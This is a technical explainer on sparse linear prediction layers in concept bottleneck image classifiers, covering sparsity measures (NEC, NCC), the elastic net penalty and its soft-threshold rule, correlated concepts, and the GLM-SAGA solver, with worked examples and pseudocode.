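# Sparse linear prediction layers on concept scores and their accuracy cost

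## How concept scores become class predictions, and how sparsity is counted

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first scores the image on a list of named concepts, such as "striped" or "has a beak", and then computes the class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tried it on knee x-rays, with clinical signs such as bone spurs as concepts, and on photographs of birds, with attributes such as wing color. Because the image affects the prediction only through the concept scores, a person can change the prediction by changing a score. For example, a radiologist who realizes that a supposed bone spur is an artifact of the x-ray can correct its score, and the model recomputes the severity of the arthritis.

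The second stage is usually a single linear layer, in which each class has one weight per concept and its score is the weighted sum of the concept scores. A sum over thousands of concepts is too long for a person to read, so designers force most of the weights to exactly zero. Papers call the result "sparse", but they use the word for at least four different counts, and a model can be very sparse by one count and hardly sparse by another.

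### From the image to the class score

The image first passes through the backbone, a pretrained network that is normally left frozen. The backbone outputs an embedding, a list of numbers (512 or 2,048 in the common ResNet backbones) that have no individual meaning. Concept scores come from this embedding in one of two ways.

The shorter way to get concept scores uses CLIP, a model trained to place images and matching text close together. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) embeds the image and each concept phrase with CLIP and uses the cosine similarity of the two embeddings as the concept score. This needs no further training, but it makes the model depend on CLIP. If CLIP gives zero similarity to a concept that is plainly in the image, later parts of the model can't recover it.

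The other way is to learn a concept layer, a matrix that turns the embedding of any backbone into concept scores. Koh and colleagues trained theirs on human annotations. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that distinguish each class, filtered the answers, and used CLIP to score every training image against each remaining concept. They then fitted the concept layer so that each output rises and falls with CLIP's scores for one concept, and dropped concepts whose outputs matched those scores poorly on held-out images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the same steps as its example of a model that needs no concept labels. Later designs change only the training signal. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, take yes-or-no concept labels from an object detector,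 and De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, take them from a multimodal language model.

With a learned concept layer, the model next standardizes each concept's scores by subtracting their mean over the training images and dividing by their standard deviation. This puts all concepts on one scale, so that a large weight means a strong influence and does not merely compensate for a narrow range of raw scores. A score of 0 then means an average amount of the concept, and a negative score means less than average.

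The final layer then computes the class scores

$$y = Ws + b,$$

where $s$ holds the standardized concept scores, $W$ has one row per class and one column per concept, and $b$ is a bias for each class. The product $W_{rj}s_j$ is the contribution of concept $j$ to class $r$ on this image. A class score is exactly the sum of its contributions plus the bias, which is why an explanation read off this layer needs no approximation.

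Take an invented model with three classes and six concepts, zero biases, and a photograph of a zebra:

| Concept | Score | Weight: zebra | Weight: tiger | Weight: horse | Contribution: zebra | Contribution: tiger | Contribution: horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black-and-white stripes | +2.0 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.8 | +2.40 | 0 | −1.60 |
| orange fur | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 | +0.50 | −1.00 | +0.20 |
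| mane | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | +0.35 |
| hooves | +1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.50 |
| whiskers | −0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.48 | 0 |
| tall grass | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Class score** | | | | | **3.30** | **−1.48** | **−0.55** |

The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, gives zebra a probability of about 97%. Most of the zebra score comes from the stripes, but 0.50 comes from the lack of orange fur, because a negative weight multiplied by a negative score is positive. An explanation would list this as "NOT orange fur (+0.50)". Oikarinen and colleagues show a real case in which a bird model identifies a red-headed woodpecker mainly by "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" adds to its confidence.

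The "NOT" label has two uses, and a concept can get it in one but not the other. Oikarinen and colleagues and De Santis and colleagues both put "NOT" on concepts with a negative weight in diagrams of a whole class, and on concepts with a negative score in explanations of a single image. So a class diagram of the toy model would show "NOT black-and-white stripes" leading to horse, while the explanation of this photograph would list plain "black-and-white stripes (−1.60)" against horse. For tiger, the class diagram would show plain "whiskers", while the explanation of the photograph would list "NOT whiskers". A negative score means that the concept scored below its training average, so the concept may still be present in the image. Among the five largest contributions to each decision on a set of bird photographs, Srivastava and colleagues found negative-score concepts 23.10% of the time in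 the label-free model and 0.56% of the time in their own.

### Real sizes, and the case for few weights

Published comparisons of these models mostly draw on six image datasets:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 general classes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, in 100 classes.
- CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about half of them for training, with human annotations of attributes such as beak shape.
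- Places365 has between one and two million training photographs of scenes, in 365 classes.
- ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, in 1,000 general classes.
- ISIC2018 has about 10,000 training images of pigmented skin lesions, in 7 very unevenly filled classes.

On ImageNet the label-free model has 4,505 concepts, so its final layer has about 4.5 million weights, of which Oikarinen and colleagues left 34,550 nonzero. The most obvious reason to keep so few is that someone has to read the result. A person recognizes an object by a few visual features, and Srivastava and colleagues chose five concepts per class as their main test setting because a user can easily inspect five. They also argue that fewer weights allow less information leakage, meaning class information that the concept scores carry beyond what the concepts' names mean. Their third reason is that models differ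 so much in their number of concepts, and in whether their final layers are dense or sparse, that comparing their accuracies means little unless they use about the same number of concepts.

### Sparse weights and sparse activations

A concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight, so it is zero if either is zero. A zero weight is fixed once training ends, which is why tall grass doesn't affect the toy model's prediction for any photograph. A zero score applies to only one image, but the same concept may matter on the next. Papers use "sparsity" for both zero weights (weight sparsity) and zero scores (activation sparsity).

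In the label-free model, only the weights are sparse. Standardized scores almost never equal zero, so nearly every concept is active to some degree for every image. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) makes the scores sparse instead. It approximates each CLIP image embedding as a non-negative combination of a few concept vectors, so most concepts score zero on any one image. Panousis and colleagues multiply each CLIP similarity by a Bernoulli gate, which is a learned random on/off switch. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) makes both the scores and the weights sparse. It subtracts a learned offset from each score, sets negative results to zero, and puts a sparse linear layer on top.

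Panousis and colleagues argue that a fixed short list of concepts per class is too rigid, because images of the same class show different things. That seems right for single predictions. But they put no penalty on the final layer's weights, so the layer doesn't provide a short list for a class as a whole. The nearest substitute they suggest is averaging each concept's probability of being on across all images of a class.

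### The four counts

**Nonzero weights per class.** Srivastava and colleagues named this the number of effective concepts, or NEC. For $C$ classes and $M$ concepts,

$$\mathrm{NEC}(W) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{W_{rj}\neq 0\}.$$

In the toy model, zebra has three nonzero weights, tiger two and horse four. That is nine weights over three classes, so the NEC is 3. Because NEC is an average, individual classes can exceed it. When Srivastava and colleagues trained models to an NEC of 5 on CUB and Places365, most classes had around five nonzero weights, but a few had more. A dense layer's NEC equals the number of concepts in its vocabulary. Accuracy at a stated NEC is called ANEC, so ANEC-5 is accuracy at an average of five nonzero weights per class. Other work has adopted the measure. For example, *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares all methods at an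 NEC of about 30.

The number of **concepts active per image** is the count of nonzero concept scores on one image, averaged over a dataset. Individual images can differ widely from this average. One ImageNet photograph in Panousis and colleagues' paper has about 217 active concepts, well under the mean for that dataset. In *AnyBottle*, by Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), the count varies by design. The model takes in concepts one at a time, in a fixed order, and stops once its confidence in a class passes a threshold, so easy images need fewer concepts than hard ones. *FaCT* (2025) notes that the count covers the concepts used for all the class scores together, and that explaining any single class score takes fewer.

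**Concepts used by any class.** This is the number of columns of $W$ with at least one nonzero entry, which is five of six in the toy model. It can stay close to the full vocabulary size even when every class has few weights, because different classes use different concepts. The label-free ImageNet model has 34,550 nonzero weights for 4,505 concepts, an average of nearly eight per concept, so probably few columns are empty. In label-free models, Schrodi and colleagues found 4,238 of 4,521 concepts in use on ImageNet, 1,820 of 2,008 on Places365, and practically all 212 on CUB. The count matters to anyone who must name, check or debug the concepts. Stammer and colleagues observe that large vocabularies tend to contain many duplicates and single concepts split into several, and that a person can review a few dozen names but not a few thousand.

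**Number of contributing concepts, or NCC.** De Santis and colleagues count contributions where NEC counts weights. Write $u_{j,r}^{(i)} = |s_j^{(i)}W_{rj}|$ for the absolute contribution of concept $j$ to class $r$ on image $i$, and sort these values from largest to smallest. Then choose a coverage level $\tau$ and find the smallest number of top contributions that together reach the share $\tau$ of the total. NCC is the average of that number over all $N$ images and $C$ classes:

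$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\min\Big\{\kappa:\ \sum_{m=1}^{\kappa}u^{(i)}_{(m),r}\ \ge\ \tau\sum_{j=1}^{M}u^{(i)}_{j,r}\Big\},$$

where $u_{(m),r}^{(i)}$ is the $m$-th largest contribution. De Santis and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95.

Suppose a class has five nonzero weights, and on some image their absolute contributions are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The total is 3.65, and 95% of that is about 3.47. The two largest contributions sum to only 3.0, so it takes the three largest, which sum to 3.5, to reach 95%. This class and image therefore count as 3 in the NCC average, while NEC counts all five weights. At 80% coverage two concepts would be enough, and at 99% all five would be needed. De Santis and colleagues prove that NCC equals NEC at full coverage, provided that no concept score is exactly zero.

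A coverage level below 100% can leave out concepts that affect the prediction. In the example, the two uncounted concepts contribute a total of 0.15, so they may determine the predicted class if the scores of the two leading classes differ by less than that. NCC also averages over every class, including the hundreds of ImageNet classes that are implausible for a given photograph. De Santis and colleagues mention that it can be computed for the predicted class alone. *FaCT* reports a related figure, the number of concepts that cover 80% of the positive contribution, which ignores evidence against a class.

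### The cap that NEC puts on the vocabulary

De Santis and colleagues proposed NCC because a low NEC also limits how many concepts the whole model can use. A layer with $C$ classes has $C \times \mathrm{NEC}$ nonzero weights, so it can use at most that many different concepts. With three classes, an NEC of 5 limits the model to 15 concepts, and to fewer if classes share any. With two classes and a single output, the limit is five. Yet a class may need many concepts to cover its varied appearances, even if only a few are needed for each image. Their example is the pineapple, which appears in ImageNet both peeled and growing in a field. Under NCC, a class can keep weights for both situations, as long as a few concepts account for most of its score on each image.

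The objection is strong for medical datasets with a handful of diagnoses and fairly weak for benchmarks with hundreds of classes, as the paper's own counts show. On ISIC2018, which has seven classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 35 of the 73 available concepts. The model trained to that target used 29, while the one trained to an NCC of 5 used 47, more than any model with an NEC of 5 could use. On CUB, an NEC of 5 allows up to 1,000 concepts, but the vocabulary has only 278, so the limit has no effect. The NEC model used 253 concepts and the NCC model used 271. On ImageNet, the limit is 5,000 for a vocabulary of 2,648, and the models used 2,343 and 2,572 respectively.

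### Converting between the counts

Many papers give sparsity as a percentage without making clear what it is a percentage of. Oikarinen and colleagues kept 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class on every dataset, which on ImageNet is under 1% of the 4,505 concepts. Panousis and colleagues, using the same concept sets, report that 8.53% of concepts, or about 384, are active per ImageNet image.

The two figures can be compared if both count the nonzero contributions to one class score on one image. In the label-free model, practically every concept score is nonzero, so this count equals the number of nonzero weights for the class, which is 25 to 35. In the gated model, no penalty pushes the weights to zero, so the count equals the number of active concepts. The last two columns below are for the gated model with CLIP's ResNet-50 backbone.

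| Dataset | Concepts | 25–35 weights per class, as a share of concepts | Share of concepts active per image | Concepts active per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 20–27% | 2.55% | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 3.0–4.2% | 9.30% | 77 |
| CUB | 211 | 12–17% | 21.3% | 45 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 1.1–1.6% | 8.28% | 182 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 0.6–0.8% | 8.53% | 384 |

On CIFAR-10, the gated model is much sparser than the label-free model, using about three concepts per class score, but on ImageNet it uses more than ten times as many as the label-free model. The third column also shows a small inconsistency in the original paper. Oikarinen and colleagues report that 0.7% to 15% of the weights across their models are nonzero, but 25 weights out of 128 concepts is about 20%.

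Such a conversion requires knowing which factor of the contribution is sparse, the concept score or the weight. The gated ImageNet model has 384 active concepts per image, but its NEC is in the thousands because its weights are dense. The label-free model has an NEC of about 35, but well over 4,000 of its concepts are active on every image and have a nonzero weight for some class. Identical percentages can also measure different things. Schrodi and colleagues report that their gated model uses 0.7% of its concepts per ImageNet image, or 21 of 3,000, counted across all classes. The 0.7% at the bottom of Oikarinen and colleagues' range is a share of weights, and nearly the whole vocabulary is still in use.

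## The elastic net penalty on class weights

Training a dense final layer and deleting its smallest weights is a poor way to get a short list of concepts for each class, because a dense layer spreads its evidence over many weights. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) tested this on an ordinary ImageNet network, whose final layer takes 2,048 unnamed backbone features as input instead of concepts. Keeping only the ten features with the largest weights reduced the dense layer's accuracy from 74.03% to 58.46%, but reduced the accuracy of a layer trained to be sparse only from 72.24% to 69.78%.

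Most concept bottleneck models with a sparse final layer therefore build the preference for zeros into training. With the backbone and the concept layer frozen, training looks for the weights $W$ and biases $b$ that solve

$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(Ws^{(i)}+b,\ c_i\big)+\lambda\Big[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert W\rVert_1\Big].$$

$s^{(i)}$ holds the concept scores of image $i$, and $c_i$ is the image's correct class. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. $\lVert W\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of all squared weights (the L2 term), and $\lVert W\rVert_1$ is the sum of all absolute weights (the L1 term). λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the loss, and α sets the share of L1 in the penalty. The penalty excludes the biases because they don't belong to any concept.

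Statisticians call this penalty the elastic net. It reduces to the lasso (L1 only) at α = 1 and to ridge regression (L2 only) at α = 0. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

### Why L1 gives exact zeros

The effect is easiest to see for a single weight, in a simplified setting with squared error as the loss and standardized concepts that are uncorrelated with each other. Each weight then has its own separate problem. If $z$ is the value that the weight would take without a penalty, the part of the objective that depends on $w$ is

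$$\tfrac12(w-z)^2+\lambda\alpha|w|+\tfrac{\lambda(1-\alpha)}{2}w^2.$$

Suppose the best $w$ is positive. Then $|w|$ is just $w$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w-z+\lambda\alpha+\lambda(1-\alpha)w=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{z-\lambda\alpha}{1+\lambda(1-\alpha)}.$$

This is positive only if $z$ is greater than λα. The negative case is the mirror image and needs $z$ below −λα. For any $z$ between −λα and λα neither case has a solution, and the minimum lies at the kink of $|w|$, which is exactly zero. One formula covers all three cases:

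$$w=\operatorname{sign}(z)\,\frac{\max(|z|-\lambda\alpha,\ 0)}{1+\lambda(1-\alpha)}.$$

This is the soft-threshold rule. The subtraction in the numerator comes from the L1 term and the division comes from the L2 term. Division can't turn a nonzero number into zero, which is why ridge regression leaves a dense layer. The slope of the L2 term is proportional to the weight, so the term has less effect as the weight gets smaller. The L1 term has the same slope at 0.001 as at 10, so it pushes the weight toward zero with constant strength until the weight reaches zero.

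Suppose three uncorrelated concepts have unpenalized weights of 0.50, 0.20 and −0.08. With λ = 0.15 and α = 0.99, the threshold λα is 0.1485 and the divisor is 1.0015. The first weight becomes (0.50 − 0.1485)/1.0015, or about 0.351, and the second becomes about 0.051. The third becomes zero because its absolute value is below the threshold.

| Unpenalized weight | α = 1 (L1 only) | α = 0.99 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 (L2 only) |
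|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.351 | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.116 | 0.174 |
| −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.005 | −0.070 |

With α = 0.5 the threshold drops to 0.075 and all three concepts survive, though the last one barely.

Cross-entropy is not quadratic, so the weights of a classifier have no such closed formula. The threshold carries over all the same. Write $p_r^{(i)}$ for the probability that the model gives class $r$ on image $i$, and let $t_r^{(i)}$ be 1 if $r$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, the best value of $W_{rj}$ is zero exactly when

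$$\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_r^{(i)}-t_r^{(i)}\big)\,s_j^{(i)}\Big|\le\lambda\alpha.$$

The left side measures how closely concept $j$'s scores follow the errors that the rest of the layer still makes on class $r$. A concept gets a nonzero weight only if it would reduce those errors enough to outweigh the penalty. In practice, a solver takes a small step that reduces the loss and then applies the soft-threshold rule to every weight, with λ multiplied by the step size. *Efficient Elastic Net Regularization for Sparse Linear Models* (Lipton and Elkan, 2015) derives this step as above, and GLM-SAGA, the solver that Wong and colleagues built for large datasets, also uses it.

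### Shrinkage of the weights that survive

Besides removing some weights, the L1 term shrinks every weight it keeps toward zero by the same amount, so small weights lose proportionally more. In the example with α = 0.99, the weight of 0.50 loses 30% of its size and the weight of 0.20 loses 74%. The first concept's weight was 2.5 times the second's before the penalty and is nearly 7 times the second's after it. L2 alone would have kept the ratio at 2.5. Someone who reads the sparse layer as a ranking will get the order right here but will greatly overestimate how much the leading concept dominates in the unpenalized fit.

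Some shrinkage is useful because unpenalized weights fitted to few images are noisy, but λ controls both selection and shrinkage. To drop the second concept as well, λα has to reach 0.20, which cuts the first weight to 0.30 or less. When a designer limits a layer to a few concepts per class, any loss of accuracy therefore comes both from having fewer concepts and from giving the remaining ones weights that are too small. Refitting the remaining weights without the penalty separates these two effects.

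### Why the scores need a common scale

The penalty depends on the size of the weight, which depends on the units of the score. If a concept's raw scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, a weight $v$ on the raw score has the same effect as a weight $w = v\sigma$ on the standardized score. The L1 penalty is $\lambda\alpha|v| = \lambda\alpha|w|/\sigma$. The threshold for the standardized weight is therefore $\lambda\alpha/\sigma$, which is higher for concepts whose raw scores vary less.

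If the second concept in the example had a standard deviation of 0.5 while the others had 1, its threshold would double to 0.297 and it would drop out of the layer, even though it would be as informative as before. The spread of raw CLIP similarities varies between phrases for reasons that have little to do with the class, so without standardization the choice of concepts would partly reflect how CLIP responds to their wording.

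*Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, recommends standardizing for a second reason, which is that the optimizer is sensitive to the scale of its inputs. It also recommends computing the mean and standard deviation on the training data only and applying the same values to the test data. The guide makes an exception for features with a natural scale, such as yes-or-no indicators, so whether to standardize human-annotated concepts is a real choice. A concept present in 1% of images has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so on the raw scale its threshold is ten times that of a standardized concept. Standardizing removes that disadvantage, but an image with the concept then gets a score of almost 10, and even a small weight can produce a large contribution.

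### Correlated concepts

Generated concept lists contain many phrases whose scores are correlated across images. Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 list each class's features, its superclasses, and things commonly seen around it, and the answers for one class tend to appear in the same photographs. They deleted any concept whose text embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one already on the list. This filter catches synonyms, but because it compares wording, "four wheels" and "a car tire" can both pass it and still have almost the same scores on every image.

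In the extreme case where two concepts have identical scores, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. If that sum is 0.4, the weights could be 0.4 and 0, 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.2 and 0.2. The L1 term is 0.4 for all three splits, so L1 alone doesn't determine which is best. The sums of squares are 0.16, 0.10 and 0.08, so adding any amount of L2 makes the equal split the single best choice. Wong and colleagues list this grouping of correlated features as a benefit of the L2 term, along with better performance and a unique solution.

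At α = 0.99, however, the penalty favors an equal split only very weakly. With λ = 0.15, the full penalty on the pair is about 0.06, and splitting the weight equally saves only 0.00006 compared with putting it all on one concept. The L2 term's gradient matches the L1 term's only when a weight reaches 99, whereas weights on standardized scores are typically around 1 or less. Exact duplicates still share their weight equally, but real concepts are never exact duplicates, and a small difference in usefulness is enough to outweigh the L2 term.

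For example, suppose two standardized concepts have a correlation of 0.95, and their unpenalized weights would be 0.50 and 0.48 if each were the only concept in the layer. With squared error, λ = 0.15 and α = 0.99, the first concept gets a weight of 0.351 and the second gets exactly zero. Pure L1 also drops the second. With α = 0.5, both stay in the layer, with weights of 0.285 and 0.125. If a slightly different set of training photographs swapped the 0.50 and the 0.48, the layer at α = 0.99 would list the second concept and leave out the first, and its predictions would hardly change. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, so differences of this size can easily be due to chance. Grisel (2017), in *Logistic regression with elastic net regularization*, a message to scikit-learn's mailing list, also warns that with small training sets, even a good solver's selection may not be stable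 when the data are resampled.

Some of this redundancy is unavoidable in the largest label-free model. Its 4,505 concept scores on ImageNet are all linear functions of an embedding with 2,048 numbers, so at least 2,457 of the standardized scores are exact weighted sums of the others. Infinitely many weight matrices therefore give identical predictions, and the penalty determines which of them training returns.

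If a sparse layer gives "four wheels" a nonzero weight for a class and "a car tire" a weight of zero, changing the tire score doesn't change the model's score for that class. This doesn't show that tires are irrelevant to recognizing the class, or that wheels are what matters in the photograph, because the listed concept may stand for a group of correlated ones. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) caution that their concept weights may not reflect causal effects, and that estimating those effects would require accounting for interactions between concepts.

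Editing experiments by Yuksekgonul and colleagues show why this matters to someone who wants to repair a model. In one of ten scenarios, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, and the test photographs of tables did not. Setting the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero, and making the corresponding edit in the other scenarios, raised average test accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Fine-tuning on images like the test images reached 85.9%. Part of the gap could come from concepts that correlate with "dog" and still contribute to the score for "table". Removing a large weight also leaves the edited class with lower scores than other classes, which could explain some of the gap too. When they scaled up the remaining weights to compensate, accuracy rose to 75.0%.

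A lower α would keep more concepts from each correlated group, but in the three-concept example, α = 0.5 also kept the nearly useless third concept. Shortening the list again would require a larger λ, which would shrink the weights more, and near-duplicates would take up several of the few places on the list. For a list of five concepts per class, α = 0.99 seems sensible, as long as nobody takes a concept's absence from the list as evidence that it is irrelevant to the class.

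### The penalty in post-hoc and label-free models

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models apply the elastic net to a different kind of score. To convert an already trained network, Yuksekgonul and colleagues find a direction in its embedding space for each concept. They either train a linear classifier on 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, or take CLIP's text embedding of the concept's name. The concept score is the length of the image embedding's projection onto that direction, divided by the length of the concept vector. The final layer then minimizes the average loss plus

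$$\frac{\lambda}{MC}\Big[\alpha\lVert W\rVert_1+(1-\alpha)\lVert W\rVert_2^2\Big],$$

where $M$ is the number of concepts and $C$ the number of classes. Oikarinen and colleagues write the same kind of penalty without dividing by $M$ and $C$. Both teams set α to 0.99, but almost everything else differs:

| | Post-hoc models | Label-free models |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the formula | average over images | sum over images |
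| Factor on the penalty | λ divided by concepts × classes | λ |
| L2 term | squared, without the ½ | with the ½, but printed without the square |
| Concept scores | projections onto concept vectors | standardized |
| Solver | SGDClassifier, from scikit-learn | GLM-SAGA |
| How λ was set | tuned on validation data for each dataset | adjusted until each class had 25–35 nonzero weights |

The missing square is probably a misprint, because GLM-SAGA minimizes the squared version. The missing ½ has little effect at α = 0.99, but the other differences matter a great deal. If the loss is a sum over ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, λ must be 1.3 million times as large as under an average to give the same layer. The sum may be only a matter of notation, though, because GLM-SAGA's objective uses an average. The scale of the scores changes the effective threshold for every concept, as shown above.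 Scikit-learn also fits a separate classifier for each class against all the others, whereas the label-free model fits all classes together under one softmax.

For these reasons, λ in one paper can't be used to judge sparsity in the other, and even within the post-hoc paper the values are hard to compare. For CIFAR-100, the appendix gives the strength as 2.0 divided by the product of the number of classes and the number of concepts, or about 0.00012 with 100 classes and 170 concepts. For CUB, it gives 0.01 divided by the same product, or about 0.00000045 with 200 classes and 112 concepts. If the solver received that value, the penalty was close to zero and the CUB layer was probably nearly dense. A copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, uses a λ of 0.0002 for the CUB model, roughly 450 times as strong if the code passes it on unchanged. The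 same instructions describe choosing this setting as "a bit tedious" and suggest trying different values of λ and α while watching the weights. NEC is the safer basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on these conventions.

The setting names are also easy to confuse. In scikit-learn, `alpha` is the penalty strength, here λ, and `l1_ratio` is the mix, here α. The *SGDClassifier* reference page gives `l1_ratio` a default of 0.15, which is mostly L2, but the classifier's default penalty has no L1 term. The default learning rate schedule also depends on the strength, so changing λ changes the solver's step sizes as well as the objective it minimizes.

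### Whether SGDClassifier reaches exact zeros

Scikit-learn's SGDClassifier trains by stochastic gradient descent, estimating the slope of the loss from one image at a time and adjusting the weights after each. When the L1 penalty would push a weight across zero, scikit-learn sets the weight to exactly 0.0. If it only added the slope of the L1 penalty to each update, weights would jump back and forth across zero and almost never land on it. A post-hoc model fitted with SGDClassifier can therefore have weights that are exactly zero, and it is legitimate to count them.

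Whether they are the right zeros is less certain. The estimate from a single image is noisy, and a weight that belongs at zero can get knocked away from it shortly before training ends. The method behind SGDClassifier comes from Tsuruoka, Tsujii and Ananiadou (2009), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Training for L1-regularized Log-linear Models with Cumulative Penalty*, who reduced this problem by keeping a running account for each weight. The account records how much L1 penalty the weight should have received so far and how much it has actually received, and each update applies the difference. They compared several ways of training a model that divides sentences into phrases:

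| Training method | Nonzero weights | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Newton solver using all the data at each step | 18,109 | 93.62 |
| Stochastic, cumulative penalty | 28,189 | 93.68 |
| Stochastic, stopping at zero only | 87,792 | 93.65 |
| Stochastic, plain L1 slope | 455,651 | 93.64 |

The F-score, a measure of accuracy, is nearly the same in every row, so one cannot tell from accuracy that a layer has far more nonzero weights than it needs. The cumulative method left about 56% more nonzero weights than the full-data solver. That figure may not apply to concept models, because most text features are absent from any one sentence, while nearly every concept score is nonzero on every image. But the direction of the difference is consistent with Grisel's statement that stochastic gradient descent is poor at fine optimization with L1 or elastic-net penalties, and that SAGA, the family of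 methods that includes GLM-SAGA, finds the best set of nonzero weights much more reliably.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the final layer for the table-and-dog experiments with Adam, a general-purpose optimizer for neural networks, instead of the SGDClassifier they used in other experiments. Standard Adam has no step that sets a weight to exactly zero, so unless their code added one, those layers would have many very small weights but few exact zeros, and their NEC would be close to the full number of concepts.

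## GLM-SAGA: fitting the path from an empty to a dense layer

No formula gives the λ that will leave a chosen number of weights per class, such as five or thirty. Designers therefore fit a regularization path, a series of layers that starts at a λ so large that every weight is zero and ends at one so small that the layer is nearly dense, and then pick a layer from the series. For a dataset like ImageNet, this means solving a hundred problems in a row, each with millions of weights and over a million images. GLM-SAGA, the solver by Wong and colleagues, made it possible to do this in hours on one GPU.

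### Why coordinate descent is slow at this scale

The usual program for fitting elastic-net paths was glmnet, an R package by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani. It uses coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time while holding the rest fixed, and cycles through the weights until they stop changing. Each adjustment needs one concept's scores on all the training images. It also changes a class score on those images, so it must finish before the next adjustment can begin.

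In the label-free ImageNet model, one cycle through all 4.5 million weights would take about 5.8 trillion multiplications. A GPU can do that much arithmetic in seconds as one large matrix product, but coordinate descent splits it into 4.5 million small steps that must run in order. glmnet saves work by skipping most of the zero weights, which helps less as the path gets denser. According to Wong and colleagues, the best existing solvers struggled with problems of this size even for a single λ.

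### One update, step by step

GLM-SAGA changes all the weights at once, based on a small batch of training images called a minibatch. For each image in the minibatch it computes a residual, which is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer:

$$e^{(i)}=\operatorname{softmax}\big(Ws^{(i)}+b\big)-t^{(i)},$$

where $t^{(i)}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the layer gives a photograph of a zebra probabilities of 0.7 for zebra, 0.1 for tiger and 0.2 for horse, the residual is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2). The gradient of the loss on that image with respect to the weight $W_{rj}$ is $e_r s_j$. With a stripes score of 2.0, the gradient for zebra's stripes weight is −0.6, and a step against the gradient raises that weight.

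Plain stochastic gradient descent would average these gradients over the minibatch and take a step. But the minibatch average only approximates the average over the whole dataset, and this error doesn't go away as training goes on, because the gradients of single images still differ even at the best possible weights. GLM-SAGA reduces the error by keeping a table that stores, for each training image, the residual from the last time that image came up.

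The pseudocode that Wong and colleagues published computes the residual for squared error, as a linear prediction minus a target. The version here uses the softmax residual, which classification needs, and otherwise follows the same steps:

```
given: standardized scores s[i] and one-hot classes t[i] for N images,
       step size γ, penalty strength λ, L1 share α

E[i] ← 0 for every image i      # table of stored residuals, N × classes
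G ← 0, g ← 0                    # averages over all N images of
                                #   E[i]·s[i]ᵀ  and  E[i]
repeat until a stopping rule holds:
    take a minibatch B
    for each image i in B:
        e[i] ← softmax(W·s[i] + b) − t[i]          # new residual
    D ← average over B of (e[i] − E[i])·s[i]ᵀ      # new minus stored
    d ← average over B of (e[i] − E[i])
    W ← W − γ·(D + G)                              # gradient step
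    b ← b − γ·(d + g)
    for each weight w in W:                        # proximal step
        w ← sign(w)·max(|w| − γλα, 0) / (1 + γλ(1−α))
    for each image i in B:
        E[i] ← e[i]                                # update the table
    G ← G + (|B|/N)·D                              # update the averages
    g ← g + (|B|/N)·d
```

The gradient step uses D + G, where D is the minibatch's new gradient minus the stored gradient for the same images, and G is the stored average gradient over all images. As the weights settle, the new and stored residuals become almost equal, so D shrinks toward zero. By then G is close to the gradient over the full dataset, although each update uses only one minibatch of images. Such variance-reduced methods can converge with a fixed step size, while stochastic gradient descent has to reduce its step size gradually to zero.

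The correction matters most for weights whose optimal value is zero. For example, a weight currently at zero might have gradients of 0.30, −0.20, 0.10 and −0.12 on four training images. If λα is 0.05, zero is optimal because the average gradient, 0.02, is smaller than λα. With a step size of 0.1, a plain stochastic step on the first image moves the weight to −0.030. The soft-threshold rule then shrinks it by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the weight ends up at −0.025 and counts as nonzero.

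GLM-SAGA takes the same step using a slightly outdated table whose entries give gradients of 0.31, −0.19, 0.10 and −0.12, or 0.025 on average. From the first image, it estimates the average gradient as 0.30 − 0.31 + 0.025 = 0.015. The weight moves to −0.0015, which is within the threshold, so the proximal step returns it to exactly zero.

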